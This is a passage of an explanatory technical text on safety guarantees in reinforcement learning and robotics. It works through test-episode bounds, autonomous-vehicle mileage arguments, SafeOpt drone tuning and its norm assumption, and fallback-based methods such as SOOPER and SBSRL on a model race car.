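Running 228,000 extra episodes on a real robot would expose people to an unvalidated policy each time, whereas in a simulator it would only add expense. A policy that fails in 2% of episodes would fail about nine times during its 456-episode test.

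Pooling 500 policies with ten clean episodes each gives 5,000 clean episodes and a much better bound, of about 0.06%, but only on the average failure rate of the policies that have already run. One of the 500 could still have had a failure rate of 26%. The pooled figure also puts no limit on policy 501 unless somebody can show that it behaves like its predecessors.

These bounds all also assume that the test episodes come from the same mix of conditions as later use. Suppose the delivery robot completes 149 trips without a failure in dry weather. Those trips don't limit how often it could fail when the lobby floor is wet, and neither would a thousand more dry trips. The tester has to test on a wet floor or find a reason, such as a model of the robot's grip, to think that a wet floor makes no difference.

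### Failure-free miles

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. If each mile counts as an episode, the formula above gives 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

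That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true fatality rate were 20% below the human rate, a test would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Injuries are far more common, so showing a rate no higher than the human one takes only 3.9 million injury-free miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths, and that developers would need other methods such as simulation and scenario tests. The same problem arises with the very low failure rates that machinery safety rules require.

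The required distance is now within reach. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports over 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes a fixed failure rate, and both the cars' software and their surroundings have changed. Waymo expanded into airports between two of its analyses, and Waymo (2026) described the operating environment as having "changed substantially".

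The record is even weaker evidence for any single city. Waymo had driven about 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta by March 2026. Even if nobody had died there, the upper bound on the city's fatality rate would be about 56 per 100 million miles, roughly 50 times the human average. Quartz (2026) also reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, whereas the human fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used covers all types of road.

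### Training methods that target the tail

Since testing can't keep up with a changing policy, several groups have tried to make each update less likely to produce rare episodes with very high costs. One approach monitors the distribution of costs as the agent learns. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *SteinGate* that estimates of rare events are unstable during training, because every update shifts the distribution and successive samples are correlated.

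SteinGate therefore has the designer specify an acceptable pattern of costs instead of trying to fit the tail. The pattern sets what share of episodes should have zero cost, what share may exceed the limit, and how the rest should be spread in between. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm uses a statistic called the kernelized Stein discrepancy to measure how far the recorded costs depart from this pattern. It multiplies the discrepancy by a weight and adds the risk already present in the acceptable pattern. If the total is within a set threshold, the next update improves reward; otherwise, it ignores reward and reduces cost.

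Chemingui and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with six seeds and reported the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training. On PointGoal1, SteinGate reached 98.7%, with an average return of 9.8 in the episodes that met the limit. EVO, which does fit a model to extreme costs, reached 98.8% but had a return of only 3.7. CPO had a return of 19.2 but met the limit in only 26% of episodes.

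Chemingui and colleagues measured something different from Tetteh and Fleming, so their result on the same task may not be as much better as it looks. Their figure counts the episodes above the limit and ignores how far above it they were. The policy in the opening example would score 98% on this measure despite a CVaR of 200. SteinGate's check also ignores the size of the excess, because it treats every cost above the limit as equal to the limit, so 26 and 1,000 count the same. Chemingui and colleagues defend this by arguing that exceeding the limit is what matters. That is reasonable if exceeding the limit is already a disaster, but not if harm keeps growing beyond it. The reported share also leaves out the first 8 million steps, when the agent had learned least.

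By SteinGate's theorem, the new policy's risk stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − 2δ if the weight on the discrepancy is large enough relative to how far the update moves the policy. The guarantee therefore relies on limiting policy change rather than on fresh test episodes. But the required weight depends partly on the new policy, which has not yet run, and the probability applies to one update at a time. For 95% confidence over 500 updates, 2δ would have to be 0.0001, by the same correction as before.

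SHAPO, by Mani and colleagues, changes the policy update itself. Before each update, the algorithm searches for a nearby policy with worse predicted performance than the current one. It computes the change that would most improve that nearby policy, then applies that change to the current policy. Mani and colleagues interpret this as pessimism about a policy that rests on little data.

This gives rare, harmful actions more weight. Mani and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the policy's actions in a single state follow a bell-shaped distribution. The strength of an ordinary update is then proportional to the action's distance from the policy's mean. With their illustrative settings, their formula makes the update for an action three standard deviations from the mean about 30% stronger if the action turned out badly and about 24% weaker if it turned out well.

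Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing algorithms and tested it with five seeds on two navigation tasks and two walking robots. It improved safety, reward or both in every task, and it also made high-cost episodes rarer. For the four-legged Ant, where a fall counts as a failure, SHAPO lowered the 95th percentile of episode cost. For the two-legged Walker2d, the 95th percentile stayed near one, so at least about one episode in twenty still ended in a fall. For that robot, Mani and colleagues instead reported the 80th percentile, which SHAPO did lower.

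These are useful improvements, but an algorithm can react only to the costs it has recorded or predicted. In one version of the tail-driven penalty that Tetteh and Fleming tested, λ follows the CVaR of the ten latest episodes, and the worst tenth of those is a single episode. For the policy in the opening example, this estimate would be 0 about 82% of the time and at least 1,000 the rest of the time, while the true value is 200. SteinGate also uses small batches. Chemingui and colleagues found that it still controlled costs with 8, 16 or 32 cost samples per round of training, but even 32 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 9%.

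*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) avoids sampling the tail because the resulting updates become noisier as the tail gets smaller. It trains five cost critics and penalises actions on which they disagree. Across 175 training runs on five tasks, none of the six methods compared with BCPPO had both a higher return and a lower CVaR on any task. Hou and colleagues nevertheless state that the penalty does not guarantee safety, and that an action is not necessarily safe because the critics agree on it. Li and colleagues named the same weakness in COX-Q.

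## SafeOpt on a quadrotor and the assumption behind its guarantee

SafeOpt is an algorithm that improves a system by trying new settings, but only those it has first certified as safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed it for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain. SafeOpt's proof covers every trial, whereas COX-Q has no proof about the cost an agent actually incurs. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified version of SafeOpt to tune a small drone's controller in flight, which they describe as the method's first application to a real robot.

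### Thirty flights

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which has four rotors. To move it along one horizontal axis, the controller computed how far the drone should tilt:

$$u = k_1(x - r) + k_2 v$$

Here x is the drone's position, r is the target position and v is the drone's speed. The gains k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly the controller reacts to the drone's distance from the target and to its speed. Each pair of gains is a different policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues could not calculate the best pair because they had no accurate model of the drone, whose built-in software was proprietary.

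In each trial, the drone had to move one metre and hold its new position, and the researchers scored five seconds of flight. Being far from the target, moving or tilting a lot, and using large control inputs all lowered the score. They counted a pair of gains as safe if its score was above a threshold, reasoning that an unstable drone would score much worse over a long enough flight.

This definition infers safety from performance, but a controller can perform well and still be unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives the example of a high-gain controller that tracks its target closely on average but overshoots and exceeds its input limits. The paper's algorithm handles several safety constraints separately from performance, and the researchers also tested it on a quadrotor.

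The 2015 version works as follows:

1. Start from a setting known to be safe. The first pair of gains, (−0.4, −0.4), kept the drone stable but performed poorly.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far. For every setting, this statistical model gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ.
3. Compute a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ, where β sets the width of the interval. Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2.
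4. Admit only settings whose lower bound is at or above the safety threshold.
5. Among the admitted settings, consider those that might be the best and those where a good result would allow the algorithm to admit more. Test the one with the widest interval, then return to step 2.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and two untested settings both have a predicted score of 3. One is close to a tested setting and has a standard deviation of 1, so its lower bound is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 and the algorithm can test it. The other is further away and has a standard deviation of 2, so its lower bound is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and the algorithm excludes it. If testing the first setting reduces the second's standard deviation to 1.2 and leaves its predicted score at 3, the second's lower bound rises to 3 − 2 × 1.2 = 0.6 and the algorithm can test it too.

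The kernel is a formula for how closely the scores of two settings are related, so it determines how much the algorithm can learn about other settings from one flight. With the kernel that Berkenkamp and colleagues chose, the scores of two settings that differ by 0.05 in one gain have a correlation of about 0.48. If the difference is 0.1, the correlation is only 0.14. The algorithm had to choose among 10,000 pairs of gains, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, so a single flight provided almost no information about most of them.

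The researchers report 30 flights, none of which scored below the threshold. The first few settings were close to the starting one. The algorithm then tested more widely to enlarge the safe set, and finally focused on the best region. The tuned controller moved the drone to its target quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimization has no safety rule. It would have begun with gains of (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain, and those gains make the drone unstable.

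This shows that the method can work on real hardware, but it is little evidence of how often it fails. An engineer tuning another drone needs to know how likely a whole tuning run is to stay safe, and the paper reports only one run. After one run with no unsafe flights, the 95%-confidence bound from the previous section is that up to 95% of runs could include an unsafe flight. Any strong assurance about the next run therefore has to come from the proof.

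### What the proof assumes

Sui and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tests has a true score at or above the threshold. After enough trials, the algorithm also finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. It may miss a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region, because it can't cross that region to get there. Of the four parts of a guarantee, the condition, probability and period are all strong here. The difficulty is in the assumptions:

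- The starting settings are safe.
- The measurement noise averages zero and never exceeds a known size.
- The score has a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits its slope.
- The score has an RKHS norm below a known bound B.

The last assumption is the hardest to interpret. In plain words, it limits how sharply safety can change between settings. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* uses an inequality that makes this precise:

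$$|f(a)-f(a')| \le \|f\|_k\, d_k(a,a')$$

Here f is the true score, ‖f‖ₖ is its norm, and dₖ is a distance between settings that depends on the kernel. If the kernel is scaled to equal 1 between any setting and itself, then dₖ² is 2 minus twice the correlation between the two settings. For a correlation of 0.48, dₖ is about 1.02. The score can then differ between the two settings by at most about 2.5 if its norm is 2.5, or about 10 if its norm is 10.

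The algorithm needs this limit because the standard deviation σ doesn't measure roughness. With a fixed kernel, σ depends on which settings the drone has tested and on the assumed noise, but not on the scores it obtained, so thirty erratic results and thirty smooth ones at the same settings would give the same σ. β therefore has to allow for a rough function, and in the proof, β depends on B.

If the engineer assumes too low a slope limit, the algorithm certifies too large an area as safe, as with the delivery robot's corridor. Suppose a tested setting scores 1 above the safety threshold. With an assumed slope limit of 2, the algorithm certifies all settings within 1/2 = 0.5 of it. If the true limit is 5, only settings within 1/5 = 0.2 are certain to be safe.

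Controllers are a difficult case for any such limit, because behaviour can change abruptly where a system becomes unstable. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a at every step. The distance shrinks towards zero with a = 0.9999 but grows exponentially with a = 1.0001. After 100,000 steps, it is about 22,000 times smaller in the first case and about 22,000 times larger in the second. The drone also had such a boundary, since reducing its gains further from their starting values led to unstable controllers.

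### The proved width and the width in use

In Sui and colleagues' theorem, the confidence interval extends √β_t standard deviations on either side of the prediction at trial t, where

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t\,\ln^3(t/\delta)$$

and γ_t measures how much t trials can reveal about the function. Even with B = 0 and γ_t = 1, a 5% failure probability requires a width of about 280 standard deviations by trial 30. The drone flew with a width of 2. With a width of 280, the algorithm would hardly ever have admitted a new setting.

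Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to the best of their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms replaced the proved width with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2. The theorem doesn't apply to those implementations. SafeOpt's proof needs the bounds to hold for every setting and every trial at once, while two standard deviations would be a reasonable interval for a single prediction from a correct model.

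The longer study behind that summary, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested whether the difference matters in practice. The researchers generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they created 10,000 noisy data sets, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. On average, it did not for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The data came from only a quarter of the range over which the researchers checked the function, which probably made violations more common.

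They then ran the algorithms themselves, with 10,000 runs per function. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that only some settings were safe. They gave SafeOpt a slope limit 10% above the one computed from the true function. For the rows with an assumed norm, they used δ = 0.01 and a more recent proved width, which is far smaller than the 2015 one. The last row is LoSBO, an alternative the researchers propose.

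| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, width fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (true value) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
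| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance is the safety margin of the best setting found, as a share of the best possible margin.

The fixed width did well on most functions, which may be why engineers have had good experiences with it. But on one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tested something unsafe. The row with an assumed norm of 2.5 is a clearer warning, because its average failure rate of 0.859% is within the permitted 1%, yet the rate for the worst function was more than thirteen times that limit. A safety guarantee is supposed to hold for the engineer's particular system, not just on average across functions.

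A very large bound also fails, because it can keep the algorithm from exploring. In the newer formula, the width is B plus a term for noise, so a bound of 20 makes the interval extend at least 20 standard deviations on each side. Suppose the starting setting has a measured margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 after the first trial. Its lower bound is then at most 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1. The starting setting remains available because the engineer vouched for it, but the algorithm can't use it to certify any neighbours. More than two thirds of the runs with a bound of 20 never started exploring. Even with the exact norm, which no engineer would know, 30% didn't start.

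SafeOpt can also violate the safety threshold when the norm is correct but the kernel is wrong. In another test with the correct norm, the researchers made the kernel's length scale four times too long, which assumes that scores at distant settings are more closely related than they really are. The paper reports a violation rate of 12.57% over all runs but only 943 in 10,000 for the worst function. These figures conflict, but both are far above 1%.

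### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known ways of expressing the norm and finds none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some describe the norm as a kind of energy that increases when a function oscillates rapidly. This is useful intuition, but an engineer who knows the drone's mass and motor power still can't tell whether the norm is 3 or 300, or whether a guess of 50 is cautious. Others compute the norm from exact values of the function, which the engineer doesn't have.

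Adjusting the width until the algorithm behaves well would allow violations during the adjustment. SafeOpt is meant for systems where even the first failure is unacceptable, so every parameter that safety depends on has to be right before the first trial. If some crashes are tolerable, a rule of thumb may be a good choice, and the researchers say that such rules can be useful, but the search is then cautious without being guaranteed safe. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of an algorithm that relies on a norm bound.

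### Keeping the norm or replacing it

The smallest fix is Real-β-SafeOpt, which replaces the rule of thumb with the newer proved width and keeps the theorem's main assumptions, including the norm bound. It had no violations when the researchers supplied the true norm and kernel. This confirms that the proof works under its assumptions, but the engineer still has to guess the norm bound.

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) removes the norm bound from the safety rule. It keeps the safe start, the slope limit L and a known maximum noise E. After measuring a score y at one setting, it certifies another setting at distance d if

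$$y - E - L\,d \ge h$$

where h is the safety threshold. The proof takes two steps. The true score at the tested setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d on the way to the new one. With a measured margin of 1, noise of up to 0.2 and a slope limit of 2, the algorithm certifies a radius of (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. If the assumptions are true, the guarantee holds with certainty. The Gaussian process now only helps to choose which certified setting to test next, so a bad kernel or too narrow an interval can waste trials but can't make one unsafe.

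With this separation, SafeOpt's proof that it finds the best reachable setting no longer applies. The researchers suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, although they saw none in their experiments. The zero violations in the table are also not evidence that LoSBO stays safe when the slope limit is wrong, because it too received a limit computed from the true function.

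Fiedler and colleagues suggest basing the slope limit on physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say that practitioners have to judge the assumption case by case. An engineer can't safely estimate the limit by trying settings on the real system, because those trials would already have to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned their drone in flight because they lacked an accurate model, so a slope limit from simulation would have needed a large margin for error. Still, an engineer can at least discuss and challenge a claim about how fast performance changes with a gain. That makes a slope limit a better basis for safety than a norm, even if it is sometimes just as hard to estimate.

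*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) still uses the norm but estimates it from the trial results, so nobody has to guess it in advance. A neural network makes a first estimate. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the measurements and calculates their norms. If the network's estimate is below the average of these norms plus a statistical allowance, the algorithm generates more functions and, if necessary, multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. The random functions vary less as data accumulate. In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable estimate fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

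The theorem in *PACSBO* replaces the known bound with an assumption that the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the true function's. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can be false, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few measurements. This matters because every run begins with few measurements. The theorem covers only the estimate of the norm, and *PACSBO* leaves a proof of safety to future work. In an experiment with 15 measurements on a real pendulum that a motor balances upright, the algorithm ran without a failure.

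Its successor, in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, does have a safety proof. It no longer needs a guessed norm or a separate slope limit, but it still needs a safe start, the kernel and a known noise level. It adds the assumption that the true function's norm behaves like one more random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. If so, a bound larger than nearly all of 1,000 generated norms is probably larger than the true norm too.

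With the settings in the paper's experiments, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that the probability of every trial in a run being safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. It therefore permits an unsafe trial in roughly one run in nine. A designer can require a higher probability, but the algorithm must then use a larger norm bound or generate more functions.

The estimates were more reliable than this in a test on 200 artificial functions, where the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice. But the researchers built those functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the test favoured their assumption. They concede that nobody can sample from the process that produced a real system's reward function, and that generating functions imposes a prior belief about it. The reward function may be much rougher near instability than any of the generated functions, and a few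 smooth results from safe settings would not reveal this.

In practice, the new method still did better than SafeOpt with a guessed norm. The researchers trained policies in simulators, changed the simulated conditions, for instance by adding wind to a lunar lander, and then used each algorithm to learn a correction to the policy's actions. The new method stayed safe and improved the reward in all six tasks. SafeOpt often violated the threshold when the norm was too small, which could crash the lander, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when the norm was large. On a real pendulum, the new method improved the controller over 30 trials, all of them safe.

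Part of the improvement came from estimating the norm separately in small regions around the tested settings. A function is often roughest where the system is unsafe, and an algorithm that stays out of those areas doesn't need to allow for their roughness. Small regions also reduce computation. The drone had two gains, and 100 values for each gave 10,000 combinations, but eight parameters at the same resolution would give 10¹⁶. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes SafeOpt-type algorithms as impractical for more than about three parameters. The regional method handled eight on a simulated four-legged robot, but those parameters only corrected the actions of a neural network that had already learned to walk in an unmodified simulator.

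## A model race car that explores with a cautious fallback policy

SafeOpt kept a drone safe by certifying each pair of gains before testing it. A neural-network policy has thousands of parameters, far too many to certify this way. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), by Wendl and colleagues, instead starts with a fallback policy that is slow but believed safe. The agent may drive in its own way as long as the fallback could still take over without exceeding the cost limit. Wendl and colleagues tested the algorithm on a remote-controlled race car that has to reach a goal behind three tyres.

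### When the fallback takes over

Sixty times a second, the agent proposes a steering and throttle command. Before the car executes it, SOOPER computes

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c_{\tau}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)$$

The sum is the cost so far in this episode. Q is a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the car executes the proposed command once and the fallback then drives. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. If Φ is below the limit d, the car executes the command. Otherwise, the fallback drives for the rest of the episode.

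Suppose d = 10, the cost so far is 4, and discounting is negligible. If the forecast for the proposed command is 5, the total is 9 and the car executes the command. If the forecast is 6.5, the total is 10.5 and the fallback policy drives instead.

SOOPER makes the forecast with a dynamics model learned from driving data. Given the car's state and a command, the model predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. SOOPER simulates the fallback in this model and adds up the predicted costs, plus a penalty for the uncertainty at each step. The forecast of 6.5 might consist of a predicted cost of 4 and a penalty of 2.5. If further driving nearby reduced the penalty to 1, the total would be 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and SOOPER could allow the command it rejected earlier.

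The forecast includes the proposed command because the fallback may otherwise take over too late. A car that travels at 3 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 1.5 metres to stop. It moves 5 centimetres between commands. If the fallback takes over when a tyre is 1.45 metres straight ahead, braking can't prevent the collision, so SOOPER has to reject the command that would bring the car that close. A delay of a tenth of a second in the sensors or motors would add 30 centimetres to the stopping distance. The real car had delays in both, so the model has to predict their effects too.

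### Trying risky routes in a model

The agent learns mainly from simulated runs in the dynamics model, where a collision does no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the switching rule would bring in the fallback, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would still have earned.

Suppose the agent has earned a reward of 6 when it cuts too close to a tyre, and the fallback would earn at least 5 more, so the run is worth 11. If a wider line reaches the goal without triggering the fallback and earns 14, training favours the wider line. The agent therefore learns to stay within the limit even though cost does not appear in its objective. Wendl and colleagues tested a version without these early endings on a simulated car and on a task where a cart swings up a pole. That version still incurred high costs, whereas the agent trained with early endings triggered the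 fallback less and less often.

The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without this bonus, it might never find the best route, because the uncertainty penalty can rule that route out at the start. Collecting data nearby reduces the penalty and makes more routes available. Some earlier algorithms gathered data without regard to reward before looking for a good policy. SOOPER explores and improves its policy at the same time, and Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, its average shortfall against the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

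### What the theorem covers

According to the paper's safety theorem, the expected discounted cost of every training episode is at most d, with probability at least 1 − δ for the whole of training. It rests on four groups of assumptions:

- Random disturbances to the car's motion follow a bell-shaped distribution of known size, independently at each step.
- Known bounds limit how sharply the car's motion, the reward and the cost can change from one state or command to another.
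- The dynamics model is calibrated, which means that the car's true behaviour lies within the model's stated uncertainty for every state and command, in every episode.
- The fallback's expected cost is within d under every model that is plausible before training starts. In every state, it is also no higher than the expected cost of the best safe policy.

The second group includes a bound on the same norm that makes SafeOpt's guarantee hard to use. The fallback assumption is easier to work with. An engineer can train a policy in many versions of a simulator that differ in friction or motor strength, and penalise it wherever the versions disagree. Wendl and colleagues trained their fallbacks this way for the simulated tests with changed physics. But the result applies to the real car only if one of the versions resembles it.

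The argument for the theorem goes step by step. Handing over to the fallback at the start is safe because the fallback alone meets the limit. Each command the rule permits keeps the expected total below d if the fallback takes over at the next step, so the agent always seems able to hand over safely.

The fallback is safe only on average. Suppose the cost so far is 4 and the next command costs 1. The fallback will then cost 3 if the wheels grip, which happens 80% of the time, and 8 if the car slides. Its expected cost is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4, so the expected total is 9 and the rule permits the command. If the car does slide, the expected total rises to 13, and the fallback can't bring it back down to the limit of 10.

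A more serious problem is that the rule counts the costs the car has incurred but not the risks it has already taken. Suppose that passing close to a tyre has a 9% chance of causing a collision that costs 100, and that the fallback would add no further cost. The forecast is 0.09 × 100 = 9, which is below the limit of 10, so the rule permits the pass. If the car doesn't collide, its cost so far is still 0, so the forecast for another close pass is again 9 and the rule permits that too. After ten such passes, the probability of a collision is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. The expected cost is then about 61, six times the limit, even with a perfect model.

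The proof seems to fail where the fallback takes over. It bounds the cost of those runs by the forecast from the step before, which averages over all outcomes of that step, but in this example the fallback takes over only after a collision. The theorem therefore seems to need a further assumption or a stricter rule, such as one that deducts every accepted risk from the budget. Under that rule, the first close pass would use up 9 of the 10, and the car would have to refuse the second.

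Discounting also weakens the theorem. If γ is 0.99, a collision after 300 steps, or five seconds of driving, counts for only about 5% of its full cost. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues applied a stricter test by measuring costs without discounting.

### Results on the car and in simulation

The car's cost function reflects harm better than a count of collisions would. At each step within a tyre's radius, the cost is the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at speed incurs a higher cost than brushing against it. Leaving the arena also incurs a cost.

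Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on the real car five times, each with a different random seed. The fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. SOOPER's final reward was roughly twice the fallback's, and its average cost over the five runs stayed within the limit throughout training.

They repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, about ten minutes of driving, and the reward again improved while the cost stayed within the limit. But the recordings came from drives under the simulator-trained policy, so training the second fallback still required a policy that somebody was willing to try on the car first.

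These experiments show that a learning algorithm can improve on a fallback policy in fast hardware without high average costs. They provide much less evidence of how reliably it does so. Even if all five runs in the first experiment met the limit, up to 45% of such runs could exceed it, at 95% confidence.

The simulated tests are more extensive. In five tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained a cautious policy under one set of physical conditions and continued training under another. For the simulated car, the first set of conditions left out the forces between the wheels and the ground. They compared SOOPER with three other methods, all starting from the same policy. SAILR is an earlier algorithm that also hands control to a backup policy. CRPO and Primal-Dual are standard methods for constrained problems and don't guarantee safety during learning.

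SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks. Where another method also did, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. Each cost measurement was an average over 128 runs, so occasional runs with very high costs could have gone unnoticed.

Another test shows that a good fallback is also a useful starting point for learning. The researchers halved the goal's radius in a navigation task, which made the goal harder to find. SOOPER's fallback had learned to reach the larger goal, whereas SAILR's only braked. SAILR met the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Two versions that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes, even though one had SOOPER's fallback to protect it.

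SOOPER also kept costs within the limit in every task when the noise broke the theorem's assumption. Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1. The errors did not follow a bell curve, and the fallbacks had trained without them. Wendl and colleagues attribute the result to the fallbacks being conservative enough.

None of these tests used a model that the theorem is known to cover. The dynamics model was a group of neural networks, and SOOPER used the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, but networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, as with COX-Q's critics. The theorem prescribes the size of the uncertainty penalty, but the researchers varied it. SOOPER met the limit more consistently with larger penalties and earned more reward with smaller ones.

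### Checking a policy in every sampled model

SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning) checks a whole policy before the car drives. Vignola and colleagues published it in May 2026, and four of them had also worked on SOOPER. The algorithm samples possible models of the car from what is known about its dynamics. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost over a full episode is at most d − Δ in every sampled model, where Δ is a safety margin.

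With d = 10 and Δ = 1, suppose a policy has expected costs of 6, 8.5 and 9.4 in three sampled models. The average is about 8, but SBSRL rejects the policy because 9.4 exceeds the limit of d − Δ = 9. The check covers the entire episode, so it would include the combined risk of ten close passes. SBSRL therefore avoids the problem with SOOPER's switching rule, but it has no fallback that can take over during a run.

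SBSRL encourages exploration by also requiring the policy to pass through states whose total uncertainty is at least a set amount. The requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it. Data collection ends once no safe policy can meet it.

The safety proof relies on at least one sampled model being very close to the real system. If the next states predicted by that model are never off by more than ζ, the true expected cost exceeds the cost in the model by at most Δ, and so stays within d. To make such a close match likely, SBSRL needs M samples, where

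$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\left(1-e^{-n\left(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}$$

Here n is the number of state variables (seven for the race car), B is the norm bound, and φ(ζ) is a positive quantity that grows as ζ shrinks. With δ = 0.05 and φ(ζ) left out, the formula gives 98 samples for B = 1 and 3.6 million for B = 2.

The true requirement is higher because ζ has to be very small, and φ can't be ignored when it is. The margin Δ equals ζ√n T²C/σ, where n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, C the highest cost per step and σ the size of the noise. With seven state variables, 100 steps, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires ζ to be about four millionths.

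In practice, Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples for Gaussian-process models and only five neural networks for the car. They call the formula a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough to obtain safe policies. They also used a smaller margin than an earlier algorithm needed, and enforced the limit with a fixed penalty instead of a strict condition.

The experiments do support checking several models. In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL met the limit in every episode. A version that checked only the average model violated it in both tasks.

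The race-car test used the neural-network version of SBSRL, which the theorem does not cover. Vignola and colleagues compared it with a version that applied the cost limit only to the average of the cost predictions. Each training run lasted 75 episodes, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL stayed within the limit on average, while the other version had higher costs.

They also compared SBSRL with SOOPER and with a method with no special protection against unsafe behaviour, in five simulated tasks with 25 runs each. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more reward than the baselines that stayed safe. In the pole task, using a larger group of networks left more room below the limit but earned slightly less reward.

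SBSRL's theorem, like SOOPER's, applies only to expected cost, so the cost of a single run can still exceed d. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

SOOPER starts with a fallback policy that is safe under every plausible model. SBSRL also assumes that such a policy exists and is safe by some margin. No algorithm can guarantee safety throughout learning without a safe starting point. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study agents that must satisfy an unknown constraint in every round. They state that learning without violations is impossible unless the agent begins with a set of actions known to be safe. They treat this as a premise, but an example with two actions shows why it is true.

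Suppose a car has to drive through either a left or a right gap. One gap is icy and carries a penalty of 100, while the other carries none. The agent doesn't know which is which. If it chooses left with probability p, its expected penalty is 100p when the left gap is icy and 100(1 − p) when the right one is. For any p, at least one of these is 50 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected penalty of 10 on the first attempt. A better learning method can't help, because the agent has to choose before it has any data.

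Now suppose the car can also stay where it is, which is known to be safe. The agent can then avoid all harm by never moving, but if staying put reveals nothing about the gaps, it can never safely choose one. To make progress, it also needs a way to learn from actions it knows are safe whether other actions are safe. For example, if the engineer knows that the floor has the same grip everywhere, a gentle braking test near the start can show whether the car would hold the road in either gap.

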